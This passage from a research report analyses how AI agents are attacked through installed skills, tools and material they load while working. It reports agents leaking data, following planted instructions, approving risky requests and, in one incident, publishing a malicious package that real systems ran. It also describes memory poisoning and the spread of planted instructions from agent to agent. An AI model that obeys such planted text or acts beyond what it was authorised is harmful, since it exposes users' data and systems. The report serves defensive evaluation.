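- A flagged combination consists of skills that each pass while their union fails. The 47,075 pairs are evidence of this kind.
- A model-issued tool call is an attempt by the agent to use its tools towards the forbidden goal. Whether this happens depends on the model, the request and the surrounding software, and in the team's live tests some models issued a whole harmful sequence of commands while others refused.

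In the billing example, the two skills are flagged only as a pair. The third level would require a log of the agent calling a tool to send the configuration file. Even that would not establish harm, since the firewall might block the request. The live tests recorded the commands that models issued but did not verify what happened afterwards.

### When a union is a risk

One objection to the definition is that almost any useful agent can read files and use the network. The billing agent has to read the firm's code and download a library, so it couldn't do its job under a policy that forbids combining the two.

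SkillReact's own counts strengthen the objection. The 1,520 skills form 1,154,440 pairs, and in 82% of them at least one skill matches a forbidden pattern by itself. If a user installed ten skills at random, the chance that all ten would pass individually would be about 0.428^10, or one in 5,000, so nearly every such user would have at least one skill that fails by itself. Real users don't choose at random, but these figures suggest that the pairs a skill-by-skill scan misses are a small part of the problem as the policy defines it.

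The agent may also have both capabilities before the user installs any skills. Many coding agents can run commands, and a command can read a file and send it. For such an agent, installing skills A and B adds neither capability. A fair measure of composition would compare the same agent with and without the installed skills, but the 22.25% figure doesn't include that comparison.

Wang, Qian and colleagues reply that "safe" and "unsafe" in their study are relative to the eight capabilities and ten patterns. A skill that passes may still be malicious or badly written, and a flagged pair only has the capabilities needed for harm. They also present the shared session as a common worst case, and the audit as a way to separate plausible risks from scanner noise. Given these replies, 22.25% should not be read as a rate of attacks. But they don't settle what makes a union dangerous, because the audit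 relies on the auditor's judgment of which workflows are plausible.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, use a definition that deals with the objection better. They assess the path an agent actually follows from one skill to the next, and count harm only when it produces a harmful change in a mock environment. The risk of a path is

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given context, and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in the harmful state. If an agent passes a file from one skill to the other in 10% of its tasks, and 20% of those transfers are leaks, the risk is 2% per task.

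Suppose the engineer asks the agent to send a report to a customer. The agent reads a file and sends it, so a is high, but the engineer chose both the file and the address, so q is close to zero. The same two skills pose a risk when the agent might send a secret to an address nobody approved, because of a mistake or because of something it read. In the billing run, the risk came from the planted line in the setup notes. The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" includes exposure to untrusted content for this reason. SkillReact names one of its patterns after the trifecta but omits that part, because a scan of installed skills cannot determine what the agent will read.

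The capability union still has a practical advantage because a program can compute it in under a millisecond, before the agent acts. Measuring a and q requires many runs for each context, and nobody could do that for 211,575 pairs. Researchers could use the union to choose which pairs to test more closely.

The SkillReact team proposes a stronger use, an automatic check at installation that blocks a skill if it completes a critical pattern and warns the user about less serious ones. If the audit's rates held for these alerts, nine in ten data-exfiltration warnings and three in four credential-theft blocks would be false alarms. The team also suggests isolating skills from one another, or asking the user to confirm when data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access. In the billing example, such a request would have shown the engineer the transfer that the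 approval screen left out.

The sample limits how far these rates apply elsewhere. The 1,520 skills are less than a third of the entries the team tried to download. The download failures look mostly accidental, since the team could later retrieve 269 of the 286 it had logged, but it never logged most of the missing entries. The study also gives every pair equal weight, although a mail tool and a calendar tool are probably installed together far more often than two random skills.

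## Whether the combination causes the harm

Counting pairs in a registry shows which skills together have what a leak requires. An evaluator has to run the agent with and without the pair to show that the pair caused a leak.

The experiment on the billing agent's two skills needs four conditions, which are a control with neither skill, each skill alone, and both together. The request, the starting files, the model and the harness's built-in tools stay the same in all four. A run counts as harmful only if something changes in the test environment, such as the fake key reaching an outside address, because a model may describe an action it never takes. Suppose the evaluator does 200 runs in each condition.

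| Installed skills | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 (1%) |
| File-reading skill only | 4 (2%) |
| Request-sending skill only | 6 (3%) |
| Both | 26 (13%) |

The first skill alone adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 2, so if their effects added up, the agent would leak in 4% of runs with both. The observed rate is 9 points higher, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is evidence that the combination itself causes leaks. A fifth condition with two unrelated skills would show whether any two extra skills have the same effect, perhaps because longer instructions distract the model.

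Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, ran part of this design on 60 workplace tasks. The agent broke the task's policy in 41 runs when it had all the skills the task called for, and in 5 when it had only one of them. It completed 55 tasks in each condition, so doing less work does not explain why it broke fewer policies with one skill. However, the team tried only one skill from each set, and a different skill from the set might have caused some of the violations by itself. The requests also named the skills or steps to use, so the 41 runs do not show how often agents would combine these skills unprompted.

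### The risk of one path and of many

In the formula from Xie and colleagues, r = a × q, two firms can have the same path risk r with different values of a (how often the agent takes the path) and q (how often the path then ends in harm):

First firm: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

Second firm: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

The first firm's agent combines the skills in most tasks and rarely does harm with them. Blocking the combination would disrupt much legitimate work, so it makes more sense to inspect what passes from one skill to the other. The second firm's agent seldom combines the skills, so the firm could ask a person to approve each case without much inconvenience.

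SCR-Bench (Xie and colleagues, June 2026) reports only r. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates close to both a and r, which give q by division. The researchers hid an attacker's instruction in material the agent reads, and counted separately how often the agent formed the whole chain of skills and how often the chain had its harmful effect. These are the results for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, in two harnesses.

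| Harness | Chain formed (a) | Formed chains that end in harm (q) | Runs that end in harm (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | 54.3% | 47% | 25.4% |
| OpenClaw | 39.9% | 92% | 36.6% |

The agent formed more chains in Nanobot but did more harm in OpenClaw, so a tester who counted only chains would have wrongly judged OpenClaw to be safer.

An agent with many skills has many possible paths. For N paths with an average risk of r, Xie and colleagues approximate the probability that at least one ends in harm as:

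R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Ten skills form 90 ordered pairs. If r is 0.1%, R is 1 − 0.999^90, or 8.6%. Twenty skills form 380 ordered pairs, and R rises to 31.6%.

This is the formula for independent events, but Xie and colleagues call it a risk-accounting approximation and say it does not claim that real failures are independent. They use it to show that small risks can accumulate, and they have not measured whether paths fail independently. Failures could easily be linked, for example if the agent ignores the same approval rule each time. The combined risk is still 0.1% if all 90 paths fail in the same runs, but rises to 9% if no two paths ever fail in the same run. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that the risk is between those figures.

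Holding r fixed while N grows is probably the more serious problem. An agent follows only a few paths in any one task, so each additional skill should lower the average a. If the agent always takes exactly one path and every path has a q of 2%, the combined risk is 2% whether there are 90 paths or 380.

Two results suggest that more paths do not necessarily mean more harm. When Zheng and colleagues added randomly chosen skills to an agent's collection, its violation rate fell from 31.9% to 26.4%, although they tested only one random draw. In CompoSkill, the average attack success rate rose from 35.2% for chains of two skills to 55.4% for three, then fell to 21.8% for six, even though a collection of skills allows far more chains of six than of three.

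### Three mechanisms in SCR-Bench

SCR-Bench tests three ways one skill's output can lead to harm through another. Most of its models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so its rates are not estimates for the newest agents.

In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a file, and another acts on it. Nine models attempted each of the 150 cases five times per condition. No model caused harm in the control or with the first skill alone, and the average harm rate with the second skill alone was 1.4%. With both skills and a neutral request that did not tell the agent to link them, the average was 33.6%, ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. When the request specified both steps, the average rose only to 35.9%, so the agents that combined the skills rarely needed to be told to.

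The near-zero rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent finds a target with the first skill and then changes that target with the second. An agent with one skill can hardly do that. A harder test would be to count the harmful change however it came about, and to name the target in the request when the agent has only the second skill. For two models, the published comparison shows no increase in harm from combining the skills. Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 1.2% of runs with the second skill alone and in none with both. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm in 1.7% of runs with the second skill alone and in 1.3% with both.

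In trust transfer, the agent decides whether to install a harmful skill, either without advice or after a security-review skill has endorsed the installation. Each of five models made 401 decisions per condition. The average installation rate was 1.10% without the endorsement and 83.89% with it. Four of the five models exceeded 96% with the endorsement.

The effect is very large, but the design isolates the endorsement rather than the skill that delivered it. A note from the user or a web page might have worked equally well. The skill that the agent installs is also harmful by itself, so the test does not fit well with a definition that starts from skills judged safe individually. One could also treat this case as a supply-chain threat.

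In authorisation confusion, the agent decides whether to approve a risky request, and what it reads beforehand varies by condition. Ten models attempted 118 cases five times each. They approved 15.7% of the requests after unrelated text, 27.0% after a description of a related task, and 34.0% after a skill had given strong but non-binding advice.

The related-task condition, as Xie and colleagues define it, specifies no path from one skill to another, so 11.3 of the 18.3 points between the lowest and highest approval rates appeared before any skills were combined. The 71.8% increase in risky approvals reported in their abstract is the relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, so it doesn't measure the effect of combining skills. On 52 of the cases, they also tested a skill that reported findings without advice. Models approved 18.4% of the requests after those findings, compared with 35.1% after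 the related task description and 39.6% after the strong advice. Whether a second skill makes approval more likely seems to depend on what it outputs.

Five models took all three tests.

| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Authorisation confusion, from unrelated text to strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% to 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% to 17.6% |
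| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% to 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% to 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% to 47.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the best result on capability flow and ties for the worst on trust transfer. The average of the two is 50%, which doesn't describe its behaviour on either. A firm relying on that average would reject a suitable model if its agents cannot install anything, and would underestimate the danger by half if they can choose their own skills. *LatentTriad* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to test a risk-detection method, sensibly keeps the three mechanisms separate.

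### A request that is already harmful

In one of the SkillReact team's live tests, the user explicitly asked the agent to download and run a program while one of 13 flagged pairs was installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and then issued the command to run the program in 36. Wang, Qian and colleagues then repeated the request with three of the pairs in a more strictly isolated setup, with nine trials per model. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times.

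To check whether the Haiku result shows that the pairs are dangerous, the team kept the request fixed and changed only the installed skills. They tested six models from other developers, running three trials per model in each condition.

| Installed skills | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the flagged pair | 11 of 18 |
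| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and the flagged pair led to no more compliance than two unrelated skills. The team concludes that the explicit request and the model's disposition explain most of the compliance.

That conclusion is sound for the request tested, though the sample was small. With 18 trials per condition, the margin of error on the difference between the flagged and the unrelated pair is roughly 30 points, so the control would miss a moderate effect. The control also scored only the models' written replies, since the models had no tools to run. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not among the six models tested, and the team does not assume the result applies to it.

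The SkillReact control also could not detect the kind of combination risk in which one skill provides what another is missing. A model can write a download command without any skill, so installing the pair gave it no new ability. In SCR-Bench's capability-flow test, by contrast, the agent does the harm through the second skill.

### Whether the results conflict

The two results don't conflict, because the experiments measure different things. With SCR-Bench's neutral request, nobody has asked for harm, and the test measures whether the agent causes it by connecting two skills. In the SkillReact control, the user has asked for harm, and the test measures whether having certain skills installed makes a model more likely to comply. A pair of skills could easily raise the rate of unrequested harm without changing the rate of compliance with harmful requests.

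*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of 4,000 public skills, supports this reading because it varied both the request and the pair of skills. The researchers selected 70 pairs for each of eight harmful outcomes, such as password theft, and counted a run as harmful only if the outcome occurred in a sandbox. They wrote requests of four strengths, ranging from entirely harmless to directly asking for the harm. The same pairs generally caused more harm as the requests became more suggestive.

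When the request was harmless, the selected pairs led to harm in 17.0% of cases and randomly chosen pairs in 3.1%, so the choice of pair mattered a good deal. Comparing pairs doesn't show how much harm either skill would have caused alone.

An agent can also do harm without any skills. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents tasks with harmless goals that involved sensitive material. Even with no skills installed, the agents sometimes did something unsafe, such as printing private files that the task did not require. Adding a malicious skill raised the rate. The experiment tested single skills that are risky by themselves, so it is not evidence about combinations, but it shows why the first row of the leak table has to be measured rather than assumed to be zero.

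No test yet runs both kinds of request on the same models, under all five conditions, and counts harmful changes regardless of the route. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) adds one of the missing pieces to SCR-Bench by shuffling skills from unrelated cases into new pairs, but it uses these pairs to check whether a scanner raises false alarms, not to see what an agent does with them.

### Scanners that check one skill at a time

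Zhou and colleagues ran three commercial or public scanners on the skills in their selected pairs. Each scanner passed about 98% of the skills, so even if every flagged skill belonged to a different pair, about 96% of the pairs would contain no flagged skill. They then tested the unmodified pairs with a request that helped the agent connect the two skills but didn't ask for the harm directly. The pairs led to harm in 27.9% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

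The 98% figure is enough to establish the study's claim that skills which pass a security check can still do harm together. It is not a general pass rate for public skills, because the team had already required its candidates to pass such a check.

Liu and colleagues tested scanners more practically by removing every skill that a scanner flagged and then attacking the agent again. The agent formed the harmful chain in 63.2% of runs without a scanner, and in 31.6% to 40.8% of runs with one of three scanners. That reduction of a third to a half is not negligible for tools that don't check combinations, though at least half of the chains survived, as Liu and colleagues emphasise.

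It is hard to say how much of that reduction came from the scanners' choice of skills to remove. Removing the same number at random would also break some chains, and the published comparison doesn't include that condition. The figures also count chains formed rather than harm done. With the strictest scanner, the agent's score on ordinary work fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

Whether a risky combination passes a scan also depends on the scanner. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, found 612 risky chains among 13,598 skills that had all passed the ClawHub registry's review. A second, stricter scanner that checks skills individually rated every skill safe in only 84 of those chains (13.7%), and it flagged at least one skill in most of the others. It would therefore have given some warning about most of the 612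 chains, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the combination.

Comparing skills with one another before the agent runs can also miss harmful combinations. Zheng and colleagues had an attacker add two or three skills to collections of 49 to 73. Each added skill passed individual checks, but the violation rate across five models and three harnesses rose from 35.0% to 58.5%. A Cisco scanner that analyses skills together gave one high-severity warning for each collection before the additions and the same one afterwards.

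The team had more success with a check at the moment of action, which examines where data came from and whether anyone authorised the step. On 72 recruiting tasks with five models, the share of runs with violations fell from 65.3% to 6.7%, while completion of permitted work fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.0%. The check correctly blocked an action in 115 of the 360 runs. In another 221, the agent took no effective risky action, so blocking accounts for only part of the improvement. One model, Qwen3.6, had no violations, but the check blocked an action in only two of its 72 runs.

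## Threats from what an agent loads while running

In the billing run, the leak began with a library that the agent downloaded partway through the task. Nobody at the firm had chosen the library, so a security review before deployment could not have covered it or its setup notes.

### How the runtime supply chain differs

A software supply chain is everything a program depends on that other people made, such as libraries. An agent's runtime supply chain is the data, tools and code it selects and loads while working, rather than before deployment. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), reviews attacks on the runtime chain and contrasts it with the ordinary kind. Three of these contrasts matter most for measurement.

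| Question | Ordinary software | An agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| When does the system settle on its dependencies? | When developers build or deploy it | During the task |
| Can anyone list them in advance? | Yes, as a finite list of libraries and versions | No, because they depend on what the agent reads |
| Do outputs return as inputs? | No, dependencies run one way | Yes, an agent may later read what it or another agent wrote |

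Their example is a travel agent that searches the web for hotels near a conference in Berlin. It reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads a library that the post recommends. Nobody had vetted the post or the library when the firm deployed the agent.

Agents differ from ordinary programs in degree. Ordinary programs also fetch things while they run, and a package manager may install a newer version of a library than the developers tested. If the harness keeps a complete log, an evaluator can list an agent's dependencies afterwards, but nobody can approve that list before the task starts.

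A user installs a skill before the task, but the agent at first receives only the skill's name, location and a short description (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Skill-Inject*). It reads the full instructions during the task, when it judges the skill relevant, and those instructions may direct it to a web page that has changed since the installation.

The attacker in Yang and colleagues' review changes an agent's surroundings, for example by editing a public wiki or publishing a tool, without touching the model, its system prompt or the computers it runs on. They call this a "Man-in-the-Environment" attack, after the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts messages between two parties. Here the messages arrive intact, but their source is hostile. The attack can work because the model receives both data and instructions as text, and it has no effect until an agent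 loads the planted material.

### Threats from data

Yang and colleagues divide data threats by how long they last. Some last a single session, such as an instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads for another purpose, like the billing run's setup notes. The instruction stops working once the harness clears the record of the run, unless the agent has saved the instruction somewhere else.

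Other data threats persist because the attacker's text is stored in the agent's memory or in a knowledge base it searches. Suppose the billing agent keeps notes between tasks, and after reading the setup notes it records that this project backs up its configuration file to a certain address. A week later, another engineer asks for an unrelated change and the agent follows its own note, though the firm may have removed the library by then. Yang and colleagues cite an attack that planted such records using only ordinary queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%.

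The specification for the billing run could not detect this, because every run starts from the same clean copy. Yang and colleagues say existing agent benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, have a similar problem, which they call "episodic amnesia". A test of persistence needs at least two linked sessions. The evaluator would plant the instruction in the first, remove its source, and count harmful actions in the second.

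In the third row of the table, a threat can spread from agent to agent. If the billing agent copied the planted line into the project's documentation, every agent that later worked on the project could read it and copy it further. Yang and colleagues call this the Viral Agent Loop. They cite Morris II, an experiment in which an email assistant passed on a malicious message through its normal mail tool. This threat has to be measured across a group of agents. A useful score might be the average number of new agents each affected agent passes the instruction to, since the spread dies out if that number stays below one.

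### Threats from tools

Tool threats arise in three phases.

- At discovery, the agent turns a need into the name of a particular tool, and the attack corrupts that choice. Language models sometimes invent plausible library names, and because the same inventions recur across models, an attacker can register one. A misleading description can also make a hostile tool look like the best match for a common request.
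- At implementation, the agent has chosen the right tool but the code is bad. The tool may contain a hidden function, or installing it may bring in a harmful dependency.
- At invocation, the tool and its code are both sound, and the attack corrupts how the agent uses them. The agent may have broader permissions than the task requires, or text from the attacker may end up in an input such as a recipient's address.

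The billing leak began as a data threat, and the harm occurred at invocation. Both skills were genuine and worked as advertised, but the agent used them on the wrong file and the wrong address. A benchmark that classifies attacks by where they enter would therefore categorize this one differently from a benchmark that classifies them by what they corrupt.

### Four properties of secure tool use

Yang and colleagues say secure tool use relies on four properties: identity integrity, semantic binding (here called meaning), authority bounding and implementation integrity. They do not say how to score these properties, so the last column of this table is this report's proposal.

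| Property | What has to be true | What a benchmark would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The tool comes from the publisher that the user or agent has in mind | Who controlled the name when the agent loaded the tool, and who the genuine publisher is |
| Meaning | The tool does the job that the request calls for | The request, the descriptions of all the tools on offer, and the agent's choice |
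| Authority | Each call stays within what the user allowed | The inputs and credentials of each call, the source of each input, and what changed as a result |
| Implementation | The code does what the tool advertises and nothing else | A fingerprint of the code that ran, including its dependencies, and its effects on files and the network |

Yang and colleagues say that violating any one property is sufficient to cause harm, but it would be safer to say that it can be sufficient. If an agent downloads an impostor's date library and the library only handles dates, the identity property has been violated but no harm has occurred. A benchmark should therefore score violations and harm separately.

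*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) shows why the source of each input matters. In one experiment, Hao and Tan put an attacker's chosen destination in an image attached to an email. With a badly protected server, the agent sent its message to that destination in all five runs. With a server that checked destinations, the agent still processed the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker. A scorer that recorded only whether the agent read the image and sent a message would have found no difference between the two servers.

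The table also shows the limits of digital signatures. A signature can establish who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it, but Yang and colleagues point out that a manipulated agent can still use a correctly signed tool for something the user never authorised. Signatures on the billing agent's two skills, for example, would not have stopped the leak.

### What failed in real incidents

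In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers copied well-known skills and plug-ins for coding assistants and added words such as "improved". ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* (2026) reports that the copies mostly did what users expected but also installed password-stealing software on Windows. The security firm AIR Security dates the campaign to July 2026. On 26 November it counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, including infected apps as well as skills.

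The identity property failed for anyone who mistook a copy for the original. The implementation property failed in every case because the code did something undisclosed. Twenty of the repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so their publisher's name was correct and only the implementation was bad. The meaning property largely held, which helps explain why users would not notice. Three automated security services had also passed one of the infected skills.

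Code can also become malicious after people trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but that figure doesn't measure how many people the malicious version harmed.

AIR had demonstrated a similar weakness in June 2026, with a harmless skill whose instructions sent agents to a web page. The skill passed its checks, and AIR then changed the page. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the skill's traces on GitHub and attributed the weakness to the gap between review and use. AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents, according to Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

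Pinning a plug-in to one reviewed version works as a remedy only if the agent verifies that the code it receives matches that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in September 2026, in which four major coding agents requested the pinned version but never made this check. A benchmark that logged only the requested version would have wrongly recorded implementation as intact, so the fingerprint has to come from the code that ran.

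In another incident, an AI agent supplied the malicious code. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 in an evaluation found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. The agent then published a malicious package under that name on the public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The first weakness concerned identity, because anyone can register an unclaimed package name. One of the 15 systems was a security scanner, so this was partly a failure of the ordinary supply chain.

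### How many public skills are dangerous

Published estimates run from well under 1% to almost 50%, mainly because researchers count different things.

The most quoted figure, that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. They count deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, even if nobody intended it, as vulnerabilities. A skill that doesn't specify which version of a library it needs can therefore count as vulnerable.

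On 200 skills that experts had labelled by hand, their detector found 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 others. The team estimates that between 23% and 30% of skills are actually vulnerable. Only 5.2% of all the skills studied had a high-severity pattern, which the team says strongly suggests malicious intent.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for malice more directly. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces, searched them for suspicious patterns, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious.

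That is 0.16% of all the skills, about one-thirtieth of the 5.2%. The lower figure is probably an undercount, because skills that matched no pattern never ran, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. A skill like AIR's would have looked harmless until someone changed the web page. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a high-severity pattern as proof of intent. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills.

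Marketplace scanners give the highest figures for suspicious skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The team then checked 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs against the rest of each repository's code and documentation, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

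The 0.52% is a share of the flagged combinations, not of the 238,180 skills in the study. A consistent repository doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because an attacker can copy an entire project. The team uses its score to guide closer review. It also found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over, affecting 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations. A scan of the skills' text would not reveal this weakness, which lies in who controls the repositories.

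Experts also disagree about individual skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a review of 359 flagged skills confirmed 131 as malicious, found that 80 had both harmful and legitimate uses, dismissed 27 as false alarms and left 121 in dispute. Any percentage based on these skills depends heavily on how the 121 disputed ones are counted.

Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) gives the number of malicious skills but not the total that researchers examined, so it does not provide a rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) covers a survey by the vendor Ox Security, in which 26% of flagged skills contained hostile instructions or tool descriptions and none ran code on installation. If that is typical, scanners that look only for malicious code will miss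 many dangerous skills. Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure, so outsiders could not verify the code. A benchmark could measure the effects of those servers' tools but could not fully score their implementation.

### Three benchmarks with planted attacks

Three benchmarks from the first half of 2026 include planted hostile material to test how agents respond to it, which surveys of skills do not show.

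MCP Pitfall Lab (April 2026) covers email, document and cryptocurrency work. Hao and Tan combined these three settings with three attack families and twelve attack templates, in a simple and a compound version, and ran each combination three times, for a planned 648 runs per model. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, all now old models, and 2,579 of the 2,592 runs finished.

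A run counts as a successful attack only if a rule detects a leak or an unauthorised action and the log links it to the planted material. The agent's own account does not affect this judgment. The overall attack success rate was 31.9%.

| Attack family | What it corrupts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Content that the agent extracts from a picture | 38.7% |
| Malicious server | The tools on offer and the results they return | 34.5% |
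| Poisoned description | The text that tells the agent what a tool is for | 22.6% |

The compound attacks succeeded less often than the simple ones (27.3% against 36.5%), probably because they had more steps that could fail. The servers in the main test were deliberately built with common security mistakes, so the 31.9% success rate is not an estimate for well-built servers.

Hao and Tan also repaired the servers and repeated the tests on a smaller scale. A code scanner found 29 faults before the repairs and none afterwards. Attack success fell from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency setting and from 33.3% to zero in the email setting, but rose from 8.3% to 25% in the document setting. If each percentage comes from 36 runs, that rise is only about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. But attacks still succeeded in the cryptocurrency and document settings after a clean scan, so scanning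 the code can't replace testing the agent as it runs.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) creates 155 attack cases from 47 executable tasks in an existing benchmark by altering skills, helper scripts, stored memories and similar material. The user's request stays harmless, and a separate rule for each case checks for the unsafe behaviour the attack was meant to cause.

Attack success ranged from 15.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, to 50.3%, for GLM-5.1 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Switching GLM-5.1 to Claude Code lowered its rate by about 17 points, to 33.5%. For MiniMax-M2.7, the two harnesses differed by less than one point. Each result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

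Attacks that relied on misleading context succeeded in 58.7% of cases on average. Attacks on the programs that execute the agent's work succeeded in 19.2%, and attacks on knowledge sources and dependencies in 20.1%. An overall score would therefore depend considerably on the mix of attack types the designers chose.

*Skill-Inject* (February 2026) addresses a problem specific to skills. Skills consist of instructions, so an agent that ignored them all to protect itself could not use the skill. Schmotz and colleagues used 23 skills to build 202 pairs, each combining a planted instruction with a task. Some of the planted instructions are plainly destructive. Whether others are harmful depends on context. For example, an instruction to back up every document to an outside server might be company policy or theft.

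The team tested the ambiguous instructions under three sets of rules, which authorised the action, prohibited it, or did not mention it. When the rules did not mention the action, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of the instructions, depending on the model. An agent that respected authority perfectly would carry out all of the authorised instructions and none of the prohibited ones. Across three models for which the team published averages, agents carried out 43.1% of the authorised instructions and 26.1% of the prohibited ones.

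The 17-point difference between those two figures is better evidence of how agents treat authority than either figure alone. An agent that ignored every planted instruction would have a perfect attack score, but it would also ignore the firm's own backup policy, so its difference would be zero. Whether the action was allowed apparently had little effect on most of these agents' behaviour.

### What the success rate means

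In all three benchmarks, the tester chooses which attacks the agent faces. A success rate is therefore an average over those attacks, whereas a real attacker can try several and use the one that works best.

Schmotz and colleagues measured a simple form of this by placing each plainly harmful instruction at five different positions in a skill. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the success rate was 42.7% on single runs, and 61.1% of instructions worked in at least one of the five positions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 15.9% and 19.4%. The single-run and five-position tests used different subsets and judges, so the comparison between them is rough.

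If the five attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the earlier formula for many paths, with r as the single-run success rate and N = 5, would give 94% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 58% for Opus 4.5, far above the observed figures. The observed figures are probably lower because some instructions work almost every time and others almost never, so repeating a weak attack gains little. But an attacker who finds a strong instruction can expect to do much better than the average. Schmotz and colleagues warn that attackers who tailor an instruction to one model and task might succeed far more often than the attacks in the benchmark.

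A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because both face the same attacks. Goodhart's law applies here too, since developers may train a model to resist only the published attacks. A low score is then evidence only that the agent resists those attacks. To claim more, an evaluator needs testers who can see the agent's defences and adapt to them, with a stated limit on their attempts.

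Exposure is how often an agent encounters hostile material in its work, and susceptibility is how often it then does harm. The three benchmarks make exposure artificially high by planting hostile material in every test. For one kind of attack, the probability that an agent is compromised on a task is exposure multiplied by susceptibility, just as the risk of a path between skills was a × q.

Suppose the billing agent encounters hostile setup notes in one task out of 1,000 and does harm in 32% of those cases. That is about three compromises per 10,000 tasks. If the firm restricts downloads to an approved list and this cuts exposure by 90%, the expected number falls to about 0.3 per 10,000 tasks, but the agent's benchmark score remains 32%.

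Multiplying a benchmark score by 0.16%, the share of skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, would not give a real firm's risk either. Firms don't install skills at random, and attackers try to get theirs chosen, as the TrojanPony copies show. Measuring exposure would require a test in which the agent searches for its own tools among genuine and malicious ones, which Yang and colleagues also call for. The test would have to report how many malicious tools it included and how prominently they appeared, because a tester could get almost any exposure rate by changing either.

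## Telling combination risk from supply-chain risk

The leak in the billing run counts as a supply-chain threat because the planted line reached the agent while it was working, and as a combination risk because the agent needed two skills to act on it. If one run can fail both tests, a firm may wonder why it should pay for both instead of a single test of "tool security".

The argument for testing combination risk and supply-chain risk separately rests on two claims, that either can occur without the other and that a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged. If both are true, a firm that uses scores to choose remedies needs to know which risk a score reflects.

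### Either problem can occur alone

Evaluators can sort harmful runs by asking two questions. Is any component corrupted, meaning that someone made or altered it to do something its users would not accept? Does the harm need more than one component? Documents can be corrupted, but only skills, tools and code count as components for the second question. If documents counted too, harm from an injected instruction would always need at least two components, the document containing the instruction and the tool that carries it out.

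| | One component is enough | The harm needs several components |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is sound | The agent posts the engineer's request, which includes a customer's name, on a public help forum | The agent gets stuck, reads the configuration file with one skill and posts it on the forum with the other |
| Something is corrupted | The date library steals passwords as soon as the agent installs it | A planted line leads the agent to read the configuration file with one skill and send it with the other |

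The right-hand column is combination risk and the bottom row is supply-chain risk. The original billing run is in the bottom-right cell, where the two overlap, so it is a poor example for telling them apart. The harm in the top-left cell is an ordinary safety failure and involves neither kind of risk.

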